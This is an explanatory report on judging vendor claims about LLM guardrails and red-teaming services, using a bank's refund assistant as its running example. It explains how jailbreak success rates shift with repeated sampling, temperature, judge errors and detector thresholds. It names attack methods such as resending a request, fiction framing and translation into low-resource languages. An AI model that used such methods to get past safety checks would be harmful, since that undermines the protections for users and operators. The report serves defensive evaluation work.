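The group then ran its own experiment, collecting 49 answers at each of 49 settings for each of the same 100 requests, which come from a public set called MaliciousInstruct. On the 13B model, the chance that a single answer succeeded was about 20% at almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, where the model's choice of words is most random. (On the smaller 7B model, it rose more clearly with temperature.) But the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 answers succeeded climbed steadily as the temperature rose, so most of the jailbreak's apparent power came from counting the best of many answers.

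The arithmetic is short. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and about an 87% chance in 100 tries. A vendor could accurately report either 2% or 87% for the same system.

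The formula also explains the effect of temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on each attempt for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to a small figure. The average hardly changed, but for those other requests, repeated attempts became much more likely to succeed at least once.

Jailbreak research may have overlooked how often simply repeating a request succeeds. The Microsoft group sent Chu's 160 requests to the 7B model without any jailbreak, collected 50 answers to each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's comparison reached 88% on the same model. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges, and few companies would run a chatbot at a temperature of 2.0.

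In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested repetition at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. They sent 50 harmful requests to the 7B model. With one try each, none succeeded. With 100 tries each, 50% succeeded according to a language-model judge, and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading. The exact figure rests on only one old model and 50 requests, but a user in this experiment would have needed no skill, only the patience to resend the same request.

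The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is often wrong. Suppose an average success rate of 2% comes from one request in fifty that always works and forty-nine that never do. After 100 tries at each request, the rate is still 2%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary between requests and separates an attacker who brings a new request each time from one who keeps repeating the same request. The formula also leaves out an attacker who learns from each refusal, who should do better than it predicts. A buyer can't tell from a single-try rate which case applies, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting successes against the number of tries.

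The right number of tries to test depends on the system. If a bank locks an account after five suspicious messages, an attack that succeeds on 2% of tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once per account, so the bank should ask for the success rate over five tries.

The number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared a jailbreak that wraps the request in a science-fiction story with one that repeatedly rephrases it. When the story was allowed one answer and the rephrasing up to 25, the story succeeded on 32% of requests and the rephrasing on 64%. When both were allowed at most five answers, the story succeeded on 66% and the rephrasing on 16%. The rephrasing method also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

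### How the judge moves the score

Every attack success rate also depends on the judge. The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and translates the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model with a detailed scoring guide. Among eight attacks, it ranked first by keyword matching and last by the language model. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help.

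More sophisticated judges also make mistakes, and some overcount successful attacks while others undercount them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of its positive verdicts was wrong, so it would report roughly 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general language models were right in 81% to 94% of their positive verdicts but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. At the low end, a judge would report about 7 successes for every 100 real ones. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text also flipped the language models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

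*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, checked judges against 6,442 human-verified answers and found that standard judges greatly overestimated attack success. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different judges and different answers. But a buyer can't assume in advance whether a judge will overestimate or underestimate attack success.

Two error rates describe a judge. One is the share of real successes that it counts (its true-positive rate, TPR), and the other is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes (its false-positive rate, FPR). If the true attack success rate is *α*, the test will on average report

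TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

The table applies this to two invented judges.

| Judge | Counts real successes | Wrongly counts failures | Report if true rate is 10% | Report if true rate is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 95% | 20% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 5.9% | 25.5% |

A lenient judge distorts the attack success rate most when a system is nearly safe, because almost all the successes it counts are then errors. A vendor that used the lenient judge before installing its guardrail and the strict one afterwards could report a fall from 27.5% to 5.9% even if the guardrail did nothing. This could also happen by accident if the judge's software changed between the two tests.

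Using the same judge for every system is necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient, because a judge can make different errors on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems each fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. On one system the judge mostly counts failed attacks as successes, and on the other it mostly misses successful attacks, so the test reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. A similar problem appeared in a study that the Microsoft group cites. A rule-based judge found Anthropic's Claude Haiku safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with attack success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

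If the tester knows the judge's TPR and FPR, it can subtract FPR from the reported rate and divide by TPR − FPR. The lenient judge's 27.5% then becomes (0.275 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 10%, the true figure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful version of this correction and notes that most testing pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes. The correction needs a hand-labelled sample of answers from the buyer's own system, since the judge's error rates may differ on another system's answers.

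In one study, the choice of scoring rule could have decided a purchase. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran 225 automated attacks against each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks asked for instructions on explosives, a phishing email and help with hacking. Language-model judges counted 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40.0% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read every answer counted as successful and kept only those with concrete, usable steps. The success rate fell to 45.8% for GPT-4o and to zero for Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers were refusals, cautious general information or harmless reinterpretations of the request. The judges had often counted neatly structured refusals as compliance.

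Riegler and colleagues imagine a buyer who rejects any model with a jailbreak rate above 30%. This buyer would reject both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on the judges' scores, but only GPT-4o on the human reading. Because one person did the human reading in a single pass and kept no record of each decision, the researchers also had three automated graders apply a published scoring guide. Two of them gave GPT-4o 42.7% and 44.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 11.6% and 4.9%, so the buyer would again reject only GPT-4o. The third refused to score 51 of the answers, mostly GPT-4o's, and gave 13.6% and 1.9% on the rest, so the buyer would accept both. All three graders rated Claude Sonnet 4 safer, but the 30% cut-off led to three different decisions on the same answers, depending on the scoring method. Newer models had replaced both by mid-2026, so the figures don't show how current products perform.

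The bank can avoid much of this by choosing success criteria that need no interpretation. For example, it can check the payment log to see whether the assistant paid a refund, while deciding whether an answer is "harmful" takes judgement. For systems that take actions, applying a fixed rule to the log is probably better than having any language model judge whether an attack succeeded.

### Why most alerts can be false

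A detection rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail flags as attacks. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are attacks. A guardrail with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 950 attacks and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless inputs, so only about 9% of its 10,940 alerts are real attacks.

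If the guardrail blocks whatever it flags, nearly ten thousand harmless messages a day go unanswered. If staff instead spend two minutes reviewing each alert, they need about 365 hours a day. A better detection rate would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the far larger group of harmless messages. Even if the guardrail caught all 1,000 attacks, only 9% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

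The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of inputs that are attacks. If 1% of inputs were attacks, about 49% of the alerts would be real. Neither party knows the base rate well, because the buyer misses the attacks that get through and the vendor's other customers may have different users.

Shire and Kim (2026) found the same effect in *PIDS-Bench* using measured rates. One of their detectors had a false alarm rate of about 1.3%. If harmless inputs outnumbered attacks by nine to one, 89% of its alerts would be real. At 999 to one, which they call realistic, only 7% would be.

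### The threshold behind a detection rate

A guardrail's detection rate depends on its threshold, since a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a preprint from the vendor Constellation Network about its own detector, reports results at two thresholds. The detector flagged 95.4% of attacks and 1.0% of harmless inputs at one threshold, and 98.9% of attacks and 4.2% of harmless inputs at a stricter one. If a system received a million inputs a day, including 1,000 attacks, the stricter threshold would catch 35 more attacks and raise about 32,000 more false alarms each day.

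A buyer who saw only "98.9%" could not know this. The buyer also could not compare it with a rival's 95%, because the rival might score higher at the same false alarm rate. A detection rate alone is almost meaningless, since a filter that blocks every message detects 100% of attacks. Goehausen and Sousa collected scores for competing products from other researchers and vendors, and found that the false alarm rate was the figure published least often.

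The makeup of the test set can also hide the problem. At the stricter setting, 98.5% of the detector's alerts were real attacks, but roughly 73% of the inputs in that test were attacks. In the million-input example, about 2% of the alerts would be real.

A detector that looks reasonable can fail when the false alarm rate has to be low. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a popular small detector, on prompt injections. At its default threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, which the paper considered too many for practical use. With the threshold adjusted to lower false alarms to 1%, it caught 12.8%.

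The data a tester uses to set the threshold also matters. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1% false alarm rate, with a threshold chosen on the same harmless inputs that it then scores. The researchers admit that this favours the detectors, since a company has to choose a threshold before it sees the traffic. *Beyond AUROC* instead sets the threshold on one group of prompts and measures false alarms on another, once with prompts from Dolly, a curated collection, and once with messages from real users.

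False alarm rates can differ widely between such collections. Shire and Kim gave one detector harmless prompts on security-related topics from three public collections. It flagged 4.7% of the prompts from Dolly, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 37.0% from LMSYS. A vendor that tested only on Dolly would have reported about an eighth of the false alarm rate on LMSYS.

Shire and Kim retrained the detector with 419 extra harmless examples that resembled attacks. Its false alarm rate on prompts of the same curated kind fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on the public collections it stayed at 31%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the drop to 0.1%, but a buyer whose customers write like the people in the public collections would see no benefit. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates overstate how often the detector would raise false alarms on an ordinary chatbot. The rates are more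 relevant to a bank, whose customers do paste in scam messages.

The same detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on test data resembling its training data. F1, a common summary measure, combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real and has a maximum of 1. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns more generally that a detector with acceptable overall scores may be unsuitable in use if it blocks too many legitimate prompts.

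False alarms are more likely on long documents, by the same formula that describes repeated attacks. Some detectors cut a document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. According to *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a 2,000-word document has 402 windows. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole document is 1 − 0.99^402, or about 98%. A guardrail with a 1% false alarm rate on chat messages could therefore block nearly every contract customers upload. The buyer should ask whether the vendor measured the rate per window, per message or per document.

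### What a clean result proves

If a tester runs 300 attacks against the bank's assistant and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With no success in 300 tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 tries with no success.

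Even if an attack succeeds on at most 1% of tries, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A judge that misses successful attacks weakens the bound further. If it detects only 65% of them, 300 attempts with no recorded success rule out only success rates above about 1.5%. If it detects 6%, as the worst language model did in the comparison with human votes, they rule out only rates above about 17%.

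The rule also requires the tries to be independent and to resemble future attacks. The bank learns much less from 300 rewordings of ten attacks than from 300 different attacks. A real attacker also chooses each attack in response to what the defence has already stopped, so the 300 results no longer represent the attacks the bank faces. More tries from the same list would tighten the bound without fixing this. Only a test in which the attacker adjusts to the defence addresses it.

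### Facts that must accompany a rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* and the study by Nguyen and colleagues both end with advice on reporting attack success rates. The table combines their main points with the facts needed to evaluate a guardrail, using invented figures for the bank.

| Fact | Entry for the bank's assistant |
| --- | --- |
| What counts as success | The payment log shows a refund that the bank did not owe |
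| Goals | 200 refund frauds that the fraud department wrote from past cases |
| Access | A logged-in customer who can forward documents |
| Successes by number of tries | 2 of 200 after one try, 14 of 200 after 20 tries |
| Uncertainty | 14 of 200 is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11% |
| Judge and its errors | A fixed rule on the payment log; a person checked 50 cases and found no errors |
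| Baseline | The same frauds without the guardrail: 46 of 200 after 20 tries |
| Version | Model, guardrail and settings as they stood on the test date |
| Threshold | 0.8, which the vendor chose on customers' messages from June |
| False alarm rate | 0.4% of 10,000 messages from July |
| Expected load | About 400 false alarms a day on 100,000 messages |

The bank should also ask for a record of every attempt, with the prompt, the answer and the verdict. The Microsoft group had to run its own experiments because other researchers' logs were not detailed enough for it to recalculate their rates. With this record, the bank can have someone else judge the answers, or count the successes after five tries instead of 20, without paying for a second test.

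## Judging a vendor on paper: published benchmarks, checklists and self-disclosures

Few buyers begin by paying for a test. The bank's security team will first read existing material about the vendors on its list, such as product rankings, guides to choosing a supplier, and forms in which vendors describe their own systems. This material costs almost nothing to read, but vendors wrote much of it.

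### PINT and the case for secret test data

Lakera, which sells a guardrail called Lakera Guard, released the Prompt Injection Test (PINT) in spring 2024 and presents it as a neutral way to compare products that detect prompt injection (Lakera, 2024). PINT is a fixed test set, meaning that every product receives the same 3,007 prewritten inputs, all in English. Some of the attacks come from public collections and others from Lakera's own database, which includes attempts by players of Gandalf, its online prompt-injection game. The harmless inputs include chat messages, public documents, and texts containing the kind of phrases attackers use.

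In Lakera's own tests of eleven products, Lakera Guard came first with a score of 98.1%. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails came second with 92.8%, followed by a free detector from Protect AI with 91.6%. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield scored 84.3%, and the weakest product scored 56.4%. Lakera tested Azure in April 2024, its own product in June 2024 and Amazon's in February 2025, the newest score in the table. Vendors have had time to change their products since then, so the ranking is out of date.

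Lakera keeps the inputs to its PINT benchmark private because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera argues that developers have tuned their detectors to every public set of prompt injections, so a 99% score on one of them means little in practice. Lakera shares the data only with researchers and vendors who apply, has prepared a way to produce new versions if the inputs leak, and promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on them. It also publishes the code, so anyone can run the same procedure on other data.

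HiddenLayer, a rival vendor, shares some of these worries. It reviewed public collections of attacks and found many of them stale or badly labelled. One came from Schulhoff's HackAPrompt competition, and a large share of its 602,000 prompts are only meant to make a model say that it has been "PWNED". HiddenLayer sent samples to three language models, which refused these prompts much less often than the attacks in better collections. It took this as a sign that the models did not classify the prompts as threats, though it admits that refusals are a rough guide, because a model does not refuse an attack that works. It also advised against using a collection of 280,000 prompts that Lakera had published. Even so, HiddenLayer considers public benchmarks essential for transparency.

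Its point about transparency applies to PINT. A buyer can't see whether Lakera labelled the inputs correctly or whether the attacks resemble those the buyer expects. Lakera's choices about how to score its rivals are also hard to assess. It counted only the jailbreak part of Meta's Prompt Guard and ruled the part for indirect attacks out of scope, although some of PINT's injections are inside long documents.

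Lakera could keep its promise about training and still have an advantage, because some of the test's attacks come from its own database. If it trained Lakera Guard on other attacks from that database, the product would have learned the style of the test without seeing any test inputs. Shire and Kim's detector improved in much the same way after retraining. Lakera doesn't say that it did this, but a vendor that has collected attacks for years would have little reason not to train on them.

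As a compromise, a vendor could publish each version of the inputs after replacing it, so outsiders could check the old labels while the current test stayed secret. It would help more if an outside body held the data, because the vendor would no longer be writing the test used to judge it.

A good score on one kind of text may also not carry over to another. On PINT, the second version of Protect AI's detector scored 91.6%, against 88.7% for the first. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports a test of eleven detectors on legal contracts, some with inserted instructions meant to influence an AI reviewer. There, the second version's false alarm rate was more than ten times the first's. The second version and several other detectors flagged nearly every contract, while Meta's detectors flagged almost none. A detector's score for a contract depended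 heavily on the contract itself, even before anyone inserted instructions. None of the eleven beat a simple list of search patterns on both detection and false alarms, and the researchers judged none of them usable for this purpose. PINT may still be accurate for chat messages, but a law firm that upgraded because of its PINT score would have had far more false alarms.

### Vendors that win their own comparisons

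Other vendors besides Lakera have come first in their own tests. GuardionAI ranks guardrails in its *Prompt Security Leaderboard*. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes Alice's comparison of six detectors. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* sets the company's own results beside scores published for its competitors.

| Vendor that ran the comparison | Test data | First place |
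| --- | --- | --- |
| Lakera | 3,007 private inputs | Lakera Guard, score of 98.1% |
| GuardionAI | 30 categories of attack, including conversations | its own ModernGuard, F1 of 86.3% |
| Alice | more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages | its own model, F1 of 85.7% |
| Constellation Network | 16 public benchmarks, 12,111 inputs | its own Gate AI, on 8 of the 16 |

These vendors could have gotten their results without cheating. A company that builds a detector and a test around the same idea of an attack will tend to do well on that test, and it knows how to configure its own product. Vendors also choose which results to publish. Suppose five guardrails are equally good, and luck decides which one leads on each mix of attacks. A vendor that tries ten mixes has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of leading on at least one. Nothing suggests that any of these four vendors tried several mixes and published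 only the favorable ones, but a buyer who sees only the published comparison couldn't tell.

The choice of metric also matters. GuardionAI ranks by F1. ModernGuard caught 84.6% of attacks, far more than its three rivals, but it also flagged 16.3% of harmless inputs, while the rivals flagged 0.3% to 4.7%. On a million inputs a day, 1,000 of them attacks, ModernGuard would catch 846 attacks and raise about 163,000 false alarms. Amazon's guardrail would catch 57 attacks and raise about 3,000 false alarms, and few banks would want either product.

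F1 hides this because of the mix of inputs. GuardionAI's published rates imply that about 58% of its inputs were attacks. On such a set, a filter that blocks every message catches every attack and 58% of its alerts are real, so its F1 is

2 × 0.58 × 1 / (0.58 + 1) = 73%.

That filter would rank second on the leaderboard, well ahead of Microsoft's guardrail at 43.0%, Google's at 18.7% and Amazon's at 10.8%. The figures from Alice's test imply that about a third of the prompts were attacks, so blocking everything would score 51%, above Microsoft's 41%.

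Alice's win is still more convincing than GuardionAI's, because Alice's model caught more attacks than Amazon's guardrail (82.6% against 46.3%) and had fewer false alarms (5.4% against 9.8%). But these figures are averages over 13 languages, and results varied widely between languages. Amazon's F1 was 0.382 in French and 0.011 in Chinese. A bank whose customers write only in English should ask for the English results.

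Constellation Network gives more detail about its method than the others. Goehausen and Sousa used five-fold cross-validation, which normally means splitting the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set. They also ran a sensible extra check that kept near-copies of a prompt on the same side of the split, so the detector could not raise its score by recognising them. But a detector trained on four-fifths of a benchmark has still learned what that benchmark's attacks and harmless prompts look like, and competitors whose scores come from elsewhere may not have had that advantage.

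Other vendors have made the opposite choice from Lakera. Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* announces a comparison whose data and code the company has published in full, which lets anyone check the test but also lets competitors train on it.

A vendor can also cite a benchmark that someone else wrote. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new, to test filters for harmful content. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's top four models scored 85% or 86%. This is better evidence than a win on IBM's own test because IBM didn't write the questions. But the vendor still decides whether to announce a result, so buyers rarely see announcements of poor ones.

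### One guardrail, several scores

Buyers often see several of these comparisons at once. Amazon's and Microsoft's products appear in most of them, including *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* by the consultancy Wavestone. Wavestone used default settings and prompts from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data.

| Test | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Azure |
| --- | --- | --- |
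| Lakera's PINT | score of 92.8% | score of 84.3% |
| GuardionAI | caught 5.7%, false alarms 0.3% | caught 27.9%, false alarms 2.4% |
| Alice | caught 46.3%, false alarms 9.8% | caught 27.3%, false alarms 2.8% |
| Wavestone | F1 above 80%, blocked the most attacks | F1 above 80%, no false alarms |

A PINT score and a detection rate measure different things, so the first two rows can both be true. Lakera's description of PINT leaves out how the score combines missed attacks with false alarms, so a buyer has to work it out from the code. If the score averages the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs let through, Amazon's 92.8% requires a detection rate of at least 85.5%, even with no false alarms. If it is the plain share of correct answers, a guardrail could catch only 5.7% of attacks and still reach 92.8%, as long as attacks made up less than about 8% of the inputs.

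Differences in the attacks probably also explain some of the gap. GuardionAI's test included conversations that begin innocently and turn hostile over several messages, and an automated attacker that revises its prompts after each failure, whereas PINT contains single texts. GuardionAI also set every product to medium or medium-high sensitivity, and Amazon's false alarm rate of 0.3% suggests that this setting was cautious about flagging text. A more sensitive setting would presumably have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms, and GuardionAI didn't measure how many more.

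The two rival vendors report similar figures for Microsoft, with about 28% of attacks caught and 2% to 3% false alarms. Both had an interest in a low score for Microsoft, but they used different data, so the similarity of their figures is some evidence that they are accurate. Wavestone's better result for Microsoft may come from its use of public prompts, the kind that Lakera calls uninformative. Wavestone also attacked the three big cloud companies' guardrails with an automated red-teaming tool, and the guardrails blocked 95% to 97% of the attempts.

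A buyer who wants to compare products needs results from the same test. According to Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the software behind its guardrail catalogue treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same setup, including the same revision of the dataset. The bank could apply this rule by hand and refuse to compare Lakera's 98.1% with Alice's 85.7%.

### When outsiders ask to run the test

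Independent researchers could solve much of this problem if vendors gave them access. Palit and Woods (2025), two University of Edinburgh researchers, describe their attempt in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. In summer 2024 they searched the web, code repositories, forums and conference guides and found 13 products that filter a model's inputs and outputs, nine proprietary and four open-source. All 13 vendors or developers claimed protection against prompt injection, but some proprietary products had so little documentation that the researchers had to rely on press releases.

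They then asked the owners of the proprietary products for a trial or limited access. Only four of the nine offered free trials, and several owners did not reply. Palit and Woods could evaluate seven products which, judging by their results, were the four open-source ones and the guardrails of Lakera, Microsoft and CalypsoAI.

A single refusal to be tested is weak evidence that a product is bad. Akerlof's argument suggests that a vendor that knows its product is good should welcome a test, but a vendor may ignore two academics because their test will bring in no sales, because it distrusts their method, or because, as Grigg would have it, it doesn't know how the product would do. Buyers have independent results only for the products whose owners agreed. Palit and Woods suggest that a fuller test would need a larger budget or an organisation with the standing to bring vendors together, such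 as MITRE, which already runs evaluations of conventional security products.

The researchers built a test set of 500 prompts, 379 of them attacks, for four imaginary applications, including a banking chatbot and a French translator. They wrote some of the attacks by hand and generated the rest with three automated tools. Then they ran the set twice, once with the user's message alone and once with the application's instructions placed in front of it.

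Lakera Guard caught 50.1% of the attacks in the first run and 70.9% in the second, while its false alarm rate rose from 5.7% to 14.0%. The detection rate of Protect AI's LLM Guard fell slightly, from 60.4% to 56.2%, and its false alarm rate tripled to 36.3%. Developers who connect a guardrail must decide whether to send it the instructions or only the message, and published rankings rarely specify which option the evaluator chose.

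*InjecGuard* (2024) reports an academic test of Lakera Guard and five other filters. None of them did well on all three types of text, which were attacks, ordinary harmless text, and harmless text with suspicious wording. These results are far from the 98.1% that Lakera published for its product in the summer of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, but a buyer who expected Lakera Guard to stop 98.1% of attacks would have been badly disappointed by its performance on this test.

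The ranking could depend on which tool wrote the attacks. In the run without instructions, LLM Guard missed 1.7% of the attacks from Garak and Lakera Guard missed 42.4%. Lakera Guard did better on attacks from Houyi, missing 22.3% to LLM Guard's 46.3%. Both missed more than 85% of those from PromptMap. Palit and Woods warn that these subgroups are small, but differences as large as those between Garak and PromptMap are unlikely to be due to chance. Configuration could matter as much. In Wavestone's test, LLM Guard classified every prompt as harmless.

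Palit and Woods also give some evidence on Lakera's claim that buyers can no longer learn anything from public data. They ran the products on a public set of 662 prompts from the company deepset and concluded that all of them did better there, possibly because vendors had trained on it or because its attacks were simpler. But much of the improvement comes from their use of accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, because most of the public prompts are harmless while three-quarters of their own are attacks. The accuracy of Vigil, an open-source product, rose from 61.5% to 77.5%, but its detection rate fell from 51.6% to 45.2%. LLM Guard's detection rate also fell.

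Lakera Guard improved, catching 70.7% of the attacks in the public set with almost no false alarms. The reason could be training on public data, but it could equally be that the attacks were easier, and the study's results can't show which.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. Its attacks were modelled on other researchers' work, not on what criminals send, and it used only 121 harmless prompts, so a few errors shift a false alarm rate by several points. The products have also changed since 2024. The study is still useful because it shows how much a tester's choices could affect the result, even when the tester has nothing to sell.

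### OWASP's checklist for buying red teaming

Benchmarks cover guardrails better than red teaming, because a buyer of red teaming is paying for people's work, and a ranking of past attacks shows little about the quality of that work. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026) is a checklist meant to help buyers distinguish serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software flaws, published it in February 2026.

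Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises a guide that separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, from advanced ones, in which a model calls tools, keeps a memory between sessions or works with other models. For simple systems, a vendor should be able to hold long hostile conversations, pose as different people and attack the document search. For advanced ones, it should also be able to test whether an attacker can plant instructions in the memory or get an ordinary user's assistant to use an administrator's tools.

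The warning signs, familiar from Schulhoff's account of the sales cycle, include a stock library of jailbreaks passed off as the vendor's own work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check what the model writes but not what it does. The table pairs some of the guide's signs of a strong vendor with checks the bank could make.

| Sign of a strong vendor | How the bank could check it |
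| --- | --- |
| Custom tests that find something new | Run a free tool such as Garak first and see what the vendor adds |
| Attacks over several messages that others can reproduce | Have the vendor repeat one on the bank's system from its log |
| People confirm serious findings | Ask who confirmed each one, and for the transcript |
| Tests of actions as well as replies | Look for the attempted refunds in the payment log |
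| Reports that connect each failure to a business loss | Give the vendor the fraud department's list and see whether it uses it |

Checks like these matter because any vendor can download the guide and learn the right answers. A sign of quality helps the bank only if it is harder for a poor vendor to produce than for a good one. Any vendor can write "our experts verify every finding", but a poor vendor would struggle to repeat an attack in front of the customer because it may have no attack that works.

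OWASP's demand for reproducibility needs some care, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the guide asks vendors to test repeatedly. If an attack succeeds on 15% of attempts and the bank repeats it five times, there is a 44% chance (0.85^5) that every attempt fails, and the bank might wrongly conclude that the vendor made the finding up. The vendor should therefore report how often the attack worked, and the bank should repeat it often enough to check that rate. For this attack, 20 attempts would reduce the chance of seeing no successes to 4%.

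The guide also recommends metrics that buyers can understand, such as how often jailbreaks succeed, attacks get past the guardrail or an assistant makes an unsafe tool call. It warns against scores that come with no explanation of how severity was rated. This is good advice, but the bank would still need the facts that must accompany any such rate. The guide also advises buyers to find out how long a vendor keeps their prompts.

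People who write checklists also have interests of their own. OWASP describes its projects as open source and open to contributions from anyone, but the people with the time and knowledge to write about red teaming often sell it. OWASP's announcement of the guide names neither the contributors nor their employers, so a buyer should look for both before treating the guide as neutral. The guide doesn't obviously favour vendors as a group, since its warning signs count against many products on sale. But its demand for custom tests, human checks and work on complicated systems may favour established consultancies over cheap tools, whether or not a small buyer needs that depth.

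Testers at the penetration-testing consultancy usd made almost the opposite complaint. In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), they called the guide solid but thought it gave automated tools too much prominence. usd sells testing by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in that criticism. The testers also objected to the division into simple and advanced systems, because a plain chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions through a company's internal systems. That objection applies to the bank, whose refund assistant looks like a simple chatbot to customers but can pay out money. They also wanted tests to include the website, app and servers around the model.

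### What vendors disclose about themselves

A buyer can also ask vendors to describe their products on a standard form. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this works in American local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, uses a form called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The vendors mostly sell ordinary applications rather than security products, such as chatbots for residents or software that reviews building permits. But their customers depend on the seller's word as much as buyers of guardrails do.

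The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the FactSheets from 1 to 3 on a published scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors explained well what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got top marks for describing intended uses and limits. They revealed much less about quality. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Others gave a number that nobody could interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset.

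Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time. Customers may well want to know that, but these figures don't measure how often the reports are wrong.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Others feared that competitors would read their answers, since public-records laws can force an American agency to release what a vendor sends it. One said it would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

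Vendors also couldn't answer some questions because many build on a model from a company such as OpenAI and have no access to its training data, licences or inner workings. Completing the form requires access to the whole system, which few vendors have. Pressing them harder would not help, because the company that has the missing information is not part of the sale.

A guardrail vendor that builds its filter on another company's language model can truthfully state that it never trained the filter on a public test set. But that model's developer may have trained on the test set, since such sets are on the open web. The vendor can't rule this out, so a high score on public data may partly reflect memorization even when everyone involved is honest.

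Kuehnert and her colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products on the basis of FactSheets alone. They think the form works better as a starting point for an agency's follow-up questions, and that agencies should add independent audits, pilots or tests. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers volunteered within the coalition during the study, which may have made them more hopeful about the form than an outsider would be, so their low scores for its contents are more believable.

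The sample is small and covers only vendors that agreed to fill in a public form. These are presumably among the more open vendors, so the average vendor probably discloses even less.

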